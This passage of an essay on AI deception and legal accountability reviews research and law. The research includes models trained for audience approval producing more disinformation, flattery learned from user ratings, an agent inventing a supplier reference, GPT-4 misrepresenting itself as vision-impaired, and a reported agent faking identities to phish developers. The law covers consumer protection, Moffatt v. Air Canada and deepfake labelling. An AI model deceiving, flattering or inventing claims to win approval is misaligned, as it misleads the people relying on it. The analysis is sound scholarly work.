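A company can influence what a model says without instructing it on any particular message. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience of 20 characters played by GPT-4o-mini would prefer. For each product, the model being trained wrote two pitches and the characters chose between them. The majority's choice became a training example, so the model learned to write more like the winners. A second method also trained it to predict the characters' comments on the pitches.

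El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, which isn't necessarily deceptive. On social media, a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful.

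The gains in these figures are percentage points above an even contest, so "6.3% more sales" means that the trained model won about 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. The increases in misbehaviour are relative, and some start from very low rates. The sales and election figures also combine a gain from one training run with harms from another. The table takes both gains and harms from the same method, the one that included the audience's comments. Its last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misrepresentation (for sales) or disinformation (for the other tasks).

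| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Falsehood became more common in five of the six rows, and in the sixth it fell by more than a quarter while the model's posts became more popular. This is decent evidence that training for popularity can make a model less truthful, but much weaker evidence that the falsehoods produced the popularity. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose by only about 0.3 percentage points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only a small part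 of Llama's 5.9-point gain.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that the trained model's descriptions were more appealing, but not that their false claims were the reason.

The examples are similarly mixed. One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. This invented detail could help sell the case. Another model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the source article was at least 78, which is more likely to be a slip. El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones. A further comparison with models trained on randomly chosen messages would help show whether the audience's preferences caused the increase or the training just made the models careless.

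A company that trained a sales model this way would want sales. It need not want anyone to believe the false claim about silicone, and it would have told the model not to invent such claims. No person would have chosen that lie, though the model might have. But the company would have chosen to reward winning pitches without checking whether they were true, and it could have prevented many of the falsehoods by removing false pitches before training on the winners.

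### Flattery

Flattery can arise even when a developer is trying to reward good advice. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on users' ratings, hoping that people will rate accurate answers highly. Some users submit weak business plans because they want to know whether the plans are any good. Of these users, 80% approve of an answer that praises the plan and 40% approve of one that honestly criticises it. Training on those ratings will make the chatbot more likely to praise weak plans.

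In *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues describe how models tend to mirror the user's position on ethically complex questions. They worry that this could entrench false beliefs, increase political polarisation and lull users into handing more decisions to AI. They also cite a finding that models gave less accurate answers to users who seemed less educated, which they attribute to models imitating human text, not to flattery. If they are right, changing the ratings used in training might reduce flattery without making those answers more accurate.

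Users' ratings create the reward, but each rating concerns one answer, and the man with the weak plan may never have rated anything. It would be strange to say that he, or the thousands of people who did rate answers, chose to mislead him. The developer chose to train on ratings, but at first they may have been just a poor way of measuring good advice.

A developer may share in its chatbot's deception once it has measured the chatbot's flattery and keeps rewarding it because pleased customers come back. The developer may still regret that people believe the praise, but it now profits from their belief. If it would switch to honest answers that kept customers equally well, then by Ward and colleagues' test of intention, the false praise is a means of keeping customers and not a side effect. So who chose to mislead can change even if the chatbot's answers stay the same.

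### Banal deception

Some products give a misleading impression without making a false statement. In *Digital media and the banalization of deception*, Natale (2024) applies his idea of "banal deception" to deceptive mechanisms so ordinary that people can't easily tell them apart from the medium itself. Alexa and Siri have humanlike, gendered voices. ChatGPT shows its answers word by word, which encourages people to treat it as a person. Cinema similarly makes a series of still pictures look like movement.

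Natale doesn't think all banal deception is bad. The illusion of movement lets people enjoy a film, and a familiar voice makes an assistant easier to live with. But he argues that banal deception can do more harm than an obvious lie, because people rarely notice or question it. The female voice of a household assistant, for example, may reinforce the idea that women belong in subordinate roles.

His most important argument is that we should not call something deception only when we can identify someone who intended it, because outsiders can seldom trace a design feature to a particular decision and we would overlook features that shape what millions of people believe. This is a good reason to be wary of classifying every case as either a deceitful user or a deceitful machine, since neither category covers a company that gives its product a friendly voice.

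The concept is very broad, though, because it covers cases in which nobody has to believe anything false. People in a cinema know that they are watching a film, and Natale notes that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, can grow attached to it while well aware that it is software. The word-by-word display is an awkward example too, because a language model really does produce its text a piece at a time, although the display may mislead by suggesting that somebody is thinking and typing.

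Banal deception is a more useful idea when people form a false belief and the product benefits from it, such as when lonely users think a chatbot cares about them. Somebody at the company chose the features that encourage this belief, even if no record shows who. In Zhan and colleagues' survey, half of the participants blamed the designers for ChatGPT's misleading answers, but 21% blamed ChatGPT itself. Perhaps its humanlike manner makes it easier to blame, though the survey didn't test this.

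### Whether the line is a matter of degree

People can specify more or less of a deception. The furniture shop dictated the lie, the participants using the dial asked only for profit, and El and Zou asked for messages that were both popular and true. Any cut-off between these cases would be arbitrary. People also made important decisions in every case, such as writing the persona, picking the reward or approving the voice.

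A person who leaves the details of a lie to the system can be just as dishonest as one who spells them out. Participants who used the dial specified less than those who wrote rules, and more of them cheated. If a vague instruction turned a person's deception into the machine's, anyone who wanted to deceive would have a reason to be vague. A better test is whether the person could reasonably expect the system to reach the goal honestly. Someone who turned the dial to full profit could not expect that, but the office manager could, and so could a company that trained a model to write better sales pitches and told it to be truthful.

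This question also has borderline cases, because expectations change with experience. Suppose the manager discovers the invented reference, says nothing and gives the agent the same instruction for the next client. After a few rounds she is in effect asking for false references, though it is hard to say exactly when that began. A developer that keeps rewarding flattery is in much the same position. Still, her first, innocent instruction is easy to distinguish from the fraudster's telephone call.

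A larger part for the person doesn't mean a smaller part for the system. The fraudster on the dating site chose to mislead his victims, and he is no less a deceiver if his chatbot also selected each lie because the victim would believe it. "Who chose to mislead?" is therefore two questions: whether any person chose to have somebody misled, and whether the system selected a falsehood because it would mislead. For the cloned voice, only the first answer is yes, and for the supplier form, only the second is, provided that the agent wasn't merely guessing. The mixed cases are hard because both answers are yes or because one of them is uncertain.

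The table lists "the model" as making a choice only in that second sense. The accountability column lists the parties who bear the most responsibility, regardless of what a court might decide.

| Case | Who wanted the false belief? | Who chose to mislead? | Who can be held to account? | What would have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot told to deny being an AI | The deployer | The deployer | The deployer | Training the model to disclose when asked |
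| Chatbot given only a human persona | Possibly nobody | Unclear, as the deployer may not have foreseen the question | The deployer and the developer | The same training |
| Deception planted in training | Whoever planted it | Whoever planted it, and perhaps the model | Whoever planted it | Checking who trained the model and on what |
| Dial set to full profit | The person who set it | The person who set it | The person who set it | An interface that doesn't offer deniability |
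| GPT-4's vision impairment | Nobody, though ARC Evals supplied a false name | Apparently the model, with a researcher typing the message | ARC Evals | An instruction to be truthful about being an AI |
| Training for sales, votes or attention | Nobody | Nobody, or perhaps the model | The company that trained the model | Removing false messages before training on the winners |
| Flattery | Nobody at first | Nobody at first, but the developer if it knowingly keeps the reward | The developer | Rewarding accuracy as well as approval |
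| Humanlike design | Often unclear | The company, if it relies on users' false beliefs | The company | A design that doesn't suggest a person |

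## Who is responsible in each case

The fraudster who cloned the director's voice could go to prison, but nobody is likely to for the invented reference on the supplier form, even if the client loses just as much money. Fraud requires intent, and no person had that intent in the second case.

### The guilty mind

Lawyers call the mental part of a crime *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Countries define fraud differently, but roughly, a prosecutor has to prove that the accused knew his statement was false, or didn't care whether it was true, and meant somebody to act on it. Steffi was wrong when she told Paul that there was no philosophy talk on Friday, but she believed it, so she did not defraud him, even if he had torn up an expensive ticket as a result.

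*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) gives two reasons why the law sometimes requires a particular state of mind. This requirement protects people's liberty, and it avoids deterring them from innocent conduct that resembles the forbidden kind. For example, in *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the defendant had some understanding that his words were threatening. Otherwise people might keep quiet for fear that a court would misread them.

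Criminal intent is no harder to prove when the person used AI. The fraudster knew he wasn't the director, and a prosecutor could prove it from the speeches he collected, his account with the cloning service and the bank details he gave the clerk. AI tools may even leave more evidence than a human mimic would. The FCC could date Kramer's script to the minute because he had emailed it to the magician. If the fraudster on the dating site told his chatbot to win people's trust and take their money, that instruction is good evidence of his intent, even though the chatbot wrote the lies.

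In the supplier form case, the same search finds nobody, because the manager didn't know about the reference. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent could have intended anything, but a prosecutor can't put a model on trial either way. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) expect agents to become increasingly capable of acts that would be illegal if humans did them. Such an act can look exactly like fraud and still leave prosecutors with no one to charge. After the July 2026 incident, the UK Cabinet Office did not immediately answer when asked whether anyone had contacted the police, according to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*.

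### The responsibility gap

Somebody may be to blame even if nobody committed a crime. But Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody is to blame for the actions of machines that learn.

Matthias starts from how we assign blame when ordinary products cause harm. If a man burns down his house with a candle, we blame him, because everyone knows candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer. A learning machine fits neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so that he misses a meeting, at great cost. No one misused the lift, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do that day, because it had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

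The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is to blame for an outcome only if they controlled it or could have foreseen it.
2. Nobody controlled, or could have foreseen, what the learning system did.
3. Therefore nobody is to blame for what it did.

Matthias did not want manufacturers to escape responsibility. He thought society would not give up such machines and so had to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility. His example of a loss for which no one is to blame is a remote-controlled vehicle on Mars that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician on Earth could not have prevented it, so society bears the cost.

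The first premise is plausible, but it doesn't specify how much a person must be able to foresee. A drunk driver doesn't know which cyclist he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all, but we blame him because he could foresee that kind of accident and took the risk. Matthias considers this sort of foresight in a footnote. He says that even if we know that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that knowledge is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible. But people can be to blame for taking a risk without knowing for certain how it will turn out. If a company knows that its sales agent invents a refund policy in 3% of conversations, it knows enough to fix the agent or withdraw it.

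In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though he calls this "a different point". It is close to the central issue for someone misled by a company's chatbot, because she could argue that the company should have warned her of the danger even if no one could have predicted the exact sentence that misled her.

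The second premise is true of exact sentences but much less often true of kinds of behaviour. Kalai and colleagues gave a statistical reason to expect language models to guess, so a deployer can foresee that its chatbot will sometimes invent facts. People also keep a good deal of control. The office manager could have told the agent to show her the form before submitting it. Matthias replies that human checking is often impossible, citing a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. His reply is fair for that kind of system, but anyone in the manager's office could have read a one-page form.

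His argument is also strongest for machines that keep learning while people use them. If a model's weights stay fixed after release, its developer can test the same model that customers will get. Testing has limits, but the lift's manufacturer couldn't even test the version its customers would end up using.

Some AI behaviour surprises even careful people. AISI said that its agents had acted "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". The next organisation to run a similar test can't say the same. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that responsibility would fall in the wrong place if developers could plead that an injury was unforeseeable because the chain of events behind it was novel, complex or obscure. That seems right, within limits. Every developer can foresee that its model will say something false to somebody, and if that were enough for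 blame, no amount of care would protect a developer from it. The better test is whether the developer and the deployer took reasonable precautions against the kinds of harm they could foresee.

A small gap in blame therefore remains, covering harms of an unfamiliar kind that happen despite reasonable care. Because Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, he also concludes that the manufacturer cannot be *liable*. That doesn't follow, since the law often makes people pay for harm without blaming them. For instance, an employer who did nothing wrong may have to pay for an employee's careless mistake.

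### Judging conduct instead of minds

Ayres and Balkin worry that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, a company could escape liability by replacing an employee with a program. They propose that courts either presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or ignore intention and judge whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably. Under both rules, people and companies are liable, because they are the "real parties in interest".

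Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a man's crimes, and it invents several. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice. They compare the chatbot to a badly designed product and would ask whether its designers took reasonable care with training data, filters, testing and warnings. A user who publishes the list has a separate duty to check it.

The presumption of intention works less well than the standard of reasonable care. A capable model can predict many misunderstandings, such as the one about boiling water on a mountain, and under the presumption it might count as having intended them. The reasonable care standard avoids this result because it wouldn't require a developer to prevent every misreading.

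Ayres and Balkin also argue, rightly, that strict standards can't frighten a program into silence as they might a person, but such standards can still frighten its developer. A company that had to pay for every false sentence might make its chatbot refuse to answer useful questions about medicine or law. This is another reason to require reasonable care rather than perfection.

Their most useful principle for the supplier form is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one. If a junior employee had forged the reference, the firm could not simply tell the client that he had acted on his own initiative, and it shouldn't be able to say that about an AI agent either.

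The law can assign responsibility in these cases without treating an AI system as a person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. The court could then attribute the conduct to people or companies without giving the system any rights or status of its own.

### Misleading a consumer by mistake

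Consumer law already does much of what Ayres and Balkin recommend. Under the European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* (2005), which member states must write into their own law, a trader misleads consumers if it gives them false information about, for example, price or their rights that is likely to lead an average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Courts or authorities can order the trader to stop without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss.

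Under EU law, even a typing error can count as a misleading commercial practice. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a Hungarian named Szabó wanted to leave his cable television provider and asked which period his last invoice covered. An employee typed a 2 for February instead of a 1 for January. Szabó chose his leaving date accordingly and had to pay 5,243 forints for service he thought he had already paid for. The consumer authority fined the provider 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court cancelled the fine, partly because the provider had not meant to mislead him. According to IPPT's *Communication of erroneous information to only one single consumer* (2015), the Court of Justice ruled that false information of this kind is a misleading commercial practice even if only one consumer receives it.

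If a clerk's mistake counts as misleading, a chatbot's invented answer about a refund very probably does too. "Misleading" in the directive therefore includes plain errors, which most definitions of deception exclude. A regulator doesn't have to find out whether the chatbot was guessing or had learned that the false answer wins sales. But the directive protects only consumers, so it would not help the business client that received the supplier form.

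### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website to ask about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time but didn't get the reduced fare, although an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

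In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated Moffatt's small claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a claimant to prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the claimant reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

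The tickets had cost C$1,630.36 and would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. Moffatt won the C$650.88 difference, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

People sometimes draw broader conclusions from the case than it supports. The decision came from a tribunal, not a court, as Business Law Today points out. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The airline also lost because it had not taken reasonable care, which leaves open whether a company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly would be liable. The ruling is still a good answer to the idea that nobody is responsible for a false statement with no human author.

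### California's ban on blaming the machine

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) rules out a defence much like Air Canada's. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In a civil claim over harm allegedly caused by an AI system, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

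The law doesn't create a new right to sue, so a claimant still needs an existing ground such as negligence. Defendants can no longer argue that the machine caused the harm on its own. They can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, which was Matthias's real argument, and present evidence about causation and other people's share of the fault. Courts in California will have to decide whether a defendant must have been able to foresee the specific harm or only that general kind of harm.

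### Product liability and lost money

Foresight matters less under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* on defective products, which applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defects even if nobody was careless. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

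A smaller responsibility gap remains here. A manufacturer avoids liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, though member states can limit this defence. Proving this is much harder than proving that the manufacturer itself did not expect the defect.

The European Union directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used solely for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Its preamble expressly excludes "pure economic loss", which is money lost without any injury or damage. Someone injured by a defective device can therefore claim lost wages, but someone whom a chatbot talks out of the same sum can't claim it under this directive. The preamble also excludes information as such from the definition of a product, so a court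 may have to decide whether a chatbot's false statement is faulty software or only false information.

This omission matters because deception often causes only financial loss. In October 2026 JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave their login details to an AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). In the same month the European Parliament debated whether to revive separate liability rules for AI, which the European Commission had proposed in 2022 and withdrawn in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialists and Greens wanted new rules, while the centre-right thought Europe had enough regulation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. The new directive already covers that sort of harm fairly well, but it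 doesn't help a customer who has lost only her savings.

### The same false statement twice

Suppose Clara, who lives in an EU country, is considering a course that costs 10,000 euros. In March the school's chat assistant tells her that she can cancel for a full refund until the day the course begins in September. She pays because of this promise. In August she changes her mind and asks for a refund, but doesn't get it.

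In one version, a fraudster set up a fake school and wrote the sentence about refunds himself. In the other, the school is real and its terms forbid refunds, but its AI agent made up a more generous policy without anyone at the school knowing.

| | The fraudster wrote the sentence | The school's agent invented it |
|---|---|---|
| Who could face prosecution? | The fraudster | Probably nobody |
| What would a prosecutor have to prove? | That he knew the promise was false and meant her to rely on it | The same about some person at the school |
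| Whom could Clara sue? | The fraudster, if she can find him | The school |
| What would she have to prove? | That he lied and she paid because of it | That the promise was false and she relied on it, and for some claims that the school was careless |
| Who could face a fine? | The fraudster | The school |
| What could she recover? | 10,000 euros in law, but often nothing in practice | Up to 10,000 euros |

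The fraudster's guilt is easy to prove, but Clara may recover little from him. He has probably moved the money, and even an identified deceiver may not pay, as the New Hampshire voters found with Kramer. She might try suing the company whose model ran the chat. Ayres and Balkin hold designers responsible for foreseeable misuse, but she would have to identify a reasonable safeguard that the company had neglected. A fake school's refund policy reads just like a real one, so it is hard to think of one. The product directive would not help her either, since she lost only money and the model worked properly.

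She has several possible claims against the real school. If national law treats the agent's promise as the school's own, she can claim the refund under the contract. Ayres and Balkin think a company should not be able to object that it didn't know what its agent was agreeing to, and they cite a Connecticut statute that lets electronic agents form a contract no person has reviewed. She could also claim compensation for a misleading commercial practice, subject to her country's conditions.

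A claim like Moffatt's would work slightly differently, because damages are meant to put the customer where she would have been without the false statement. Clara would not have enrolled, so she should get all 10,000 euros back. If she would have enrolled anyway, she would have no loss by this measure and would do better to rely on the contract.

Clara is therefore probably better off if an honest company's AI misled her than if a criminal did, although the criminal is far more to blame. Her claims against the school don't depend on whether the agent was guessing or had learned that generous promises attract students.

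If the school's staff discover the invented policy in April and let it continue because enrolments have gone up, a prosecutor could then investigate them.

### Whether only the harm should matter

Clara loses 10,000 euros in both versions and needs the money equally badly either way. For compensation, it is therefore largely right that the law should consider only the harm, not who intended it. Consumer law and product liability have already moved a long way towards ignoring intention.

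Harm alone is a bad basis for punishment, because it could make Steffi a criminal for an honest mistake about a philosophy talk. Punishment is also meant to deter, which works only on someone who can anticipate the penalty and has something to lose. A fraudster who expects prison may decide that the fake school isn't worth the risk. A model may have the whole criminal code in its training data, but it has no freedom or savings for a court to take away. Retraining can change what it does, and a line in its system prompt about the consequences of lying might too. But a person has to make these changes, and the law has to give that person a reason to.

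Companies need a stronger reason to fix a deceptive agent than the duty to repay whoever complains. Suppose a school's agent invents a policy that costs 100 students 10,000 euros each, and only ten of them pursue the school. The school repays 100,000 euros and keeps 900,000. If it cares only about money, it will leave the agent alone. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists the trader's financial gain among the factors that may determine a penalty, and a large enough fine would make the agent worth fixing, whether or not anyone at the school intended to deceive. Deterrence is therefore a good argument for reserving prison for people who intend to deceive, but not for sparing careless companies from fines.

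All of these remedies need a person or company that the law can reach. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. In each case it has worked through human officeholders whom it could "locate, question, prosecute, and replace". An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position. If a stranger sets up an agent on rented computers and disappears, Clara may have a strong claim but be unable to find the owner to bring it against. This is a different problem from the one Matthias feared, which was that the machine would be unpredictable.

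## How the law deals with synthetic media

Roughly speaking, most laws on synthetic media regulate the content and the people and companies who make or spread it. Lawmakers can require labels, ban certain content, or oblige platforms to remove it when someone complains. These measures can work before anyone has identified a deceiver or proved intent. For example, a platform can take down a fake video even if the stranger who posted it has disappeared.

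Laws on false or harmful online information have multiplied. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) lists 409 laws, proposals and policies, including 11 from 2016 and 71 from 2025. Older laws often banned "false information" in general, which requires an authority to decide what is true. Courts in India and Mongolia have struck down such measures. Newer laws more often target a specific harm, such as sexual deepfakes, or the companies whose systems produce and distribute the content.

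### Labels under the EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act gives different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The furniture shop whose assistant is called Jane could therefore be both a provider and a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must also mark the output in a form that software can read, such as metadata or an invisible watermark.

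Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is artificial by the time somebody first sees or hears it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that deployers can't rely on the provider's hidden mark, because people would need special tools to find it. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

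Under Article 3(60), a deepfake is a picture, video or sound recording that AI made or altered, that resembles something "existing", such as a person, place or event, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A realistic video of an invented person can therefore be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The Commission's examples of deepfakes include a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff and an advertisement that makes a product look better than it is.

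The test is objective: it depends on how the content would appear to its foreseeable audience, and doesn't require the deployer to intend to deceive anyone. It therefore applies even if the chief executive approved every word of the congratulations. If the audience includes children, or older people who know little about AI, content that would fool them may meet the test.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that providers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. That grace period, now over, never covered the duties to disclose chatbots and label deepfakes. Nobody has to label content from before August. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

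In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code of practice to accompany the article. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show that they comply with the marking and labelling duties. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and may face more requests for information.

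### Satire, private fakes and reposts

Art and satire get a lighter rule. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the deployer must still disclose it, but in a way that doesn't spoil the work. For example, a film-maker who recreates a dead actor presumably doesn't have to keep a label on screen for the whole film. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so the ordinary rule applies if viewers may be unsure whether they are watching satire or news.

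The AI Act exempts people from the deployer's duties when they act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples include individuals who make deepfakes and spread them on social media. So a man who posts a convincing fake of a politician for his own amusement needn't label it, but the company behind the tool must mark it, and other laws, such as defamation, still apply.

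A fraudster who makes a regular income from his fakes does not qualify for the exemption for non-professional activity, because the Commission counts regular economic benefit as professional. Read literally, the disclosure rule would require a fraudster who fakes a company director's voice to deceive an accounts clerk to tell the clerk that the voice is artificial.

Article 50 also leaves a gap when people repost synthetic media. Suppose the maker of a parody video labels it properly, and a stranger crops out the label and presents the video as news. The stranger is the only person trying to deceive anybody, but he probably has no duty under Article 50 because he didn't use an AI system to make the video. Platforms that only carry the video aren't deployers either, though a separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest ones to reduce risks to elections and public debate.

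China assigns more of the labelling work to users and platforms. The Cyberspace Administration of China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and marks in metadata. Users must declare synthetic content they post, and platforms must check for the marks. If a platform finds a mark, it labels the post as AI-generated. If it finds no mark but the user has declared the content, it labels the post as possibly AI-generated. If it finds only other traces of AI, it labels the post as suspected of being AI-generated. The measures also forbid people to maliciously remove or forge labels, which would cover the stranger with the cropped parody.

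China's measures also let a provider supply content without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must keep records for at least six months. The authorities could use these records to find dissidents as well as deceivers. According to the European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, marks concern how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator when marking content.

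In 2025, the Danish government proposed instead to give people rights over their own likeness. The proposal would amend copyright law so that people could object when somebody shares a realistic digital imitation of their face, body or voice without consent, with exceptions for parody and satire. The director could then object to the cloned voice even if the recording were properly labelled. But unlike the EU's definition, the proposal wouldn't cover a realistic video of someone who doesn't exist, because there would be no one to object.

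### Intimate images and the 48-hour rule

Consent is also central to the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), which bans publishing intimate images of people without it and requires platforms to remove such images on request. The ban covers both real images and "digital forgeries", which are intimate images of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones.

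When the person shown is an adult, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly published the forgery without her consent, and that he either intended to cause or did cause psychological, financial or reputational harm. Someone who posted the image as a joke can therefore be guilty if it harmed her. The Act excludes matters of public concern and anything the person had voluntarily exposed in public. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor.

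Threatening to publish a forgery for purposes such as extortion is a separate offence. It would cover blackmail like that reported by the legislators in Hong Kong and Macao, and a prosecutor wouldn't have to show that the blackmailer meant to deceive anyone.

The definition of a forgery still depends partly on deception, so a defendant might argue that a large "AI-generated" label made his image easy to distinguish from a real one, even though the woman in it could be just as humiliated. The European Commission's guidelines avoid this problem by stating that a label does not affect whether content is illegal under other laws.

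The removal duty is simpler. A victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that she believes in good faith that it was published without her consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove it and must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. It doesn't have to establish who posted the image or why. The law also protects the platform from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith, so a cautious platform has a strong reason to remove an image before investigating the request. This helps victims, but people could abuse it to have lawful images removed.

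The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. It began doing so on 19 May 2026, after writing to 15 large companies including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). It also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, because they seemed to have no removal process. These companies risk penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

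The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he received 15 years in prison. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so the length of his sentence is a poor guide to how courts will punish the new offence alone.

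Some lawmakers want to ban the tools as well as the images. FEDIL's *AI Act update* notes that the EU now prohibits AI systems designed to make intimate images without consent. Minnesota has passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and Elon Musk's xAI has sued to block it. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) argues that people should shun such apps but that the law is far too broad and pretty clearly unconstitutional.

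### Election deepfakes and free speech

American laws on election deepfakes have already run into this problem. In 2024 California banned people from distributing "materially deceptive" election content in the months around a vote if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The ban applied only to people who knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The law allowed parody if it carried a label.

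Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued over a California law restricting synthetic media. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The First Amendment protects much false speech, with exceptions for wrongs such as fraud and defamation. Because California had restricted speech based on its content, the state had to show that the law served a compelling interest by the least restrictive means available.

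The judge accepted that protecting elections was important, but found the law much broader than necessary. It applied even if no one had been harmed. Candidates could already sue for defamation, and they and their supporters could answer a fake by exposing it. He also objected to the required label, which had to be as large as the largest text in the video and would have filled Kohls's whole screen. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He also struck down a companion law that made large platforms block or label such content, because it conflicted with a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

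California's ban failed even though it required that the speaker knew the truth, because it lacked a close link to harm. The judge's faith in rebuttal seems optimistic for a fake that appears on the eve of an election, when there may be no time to answer it. But the ban began 120 days before the vote, which leaves plenty of time. A ban limited to the last few days, and to lies about when or how to vote, would have a better chance of being upheld. The FCC's ruling on AI-voiced robocalls is also easier to defend because it restricts a method of calling people, whatever the message.

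### How much content carries a label

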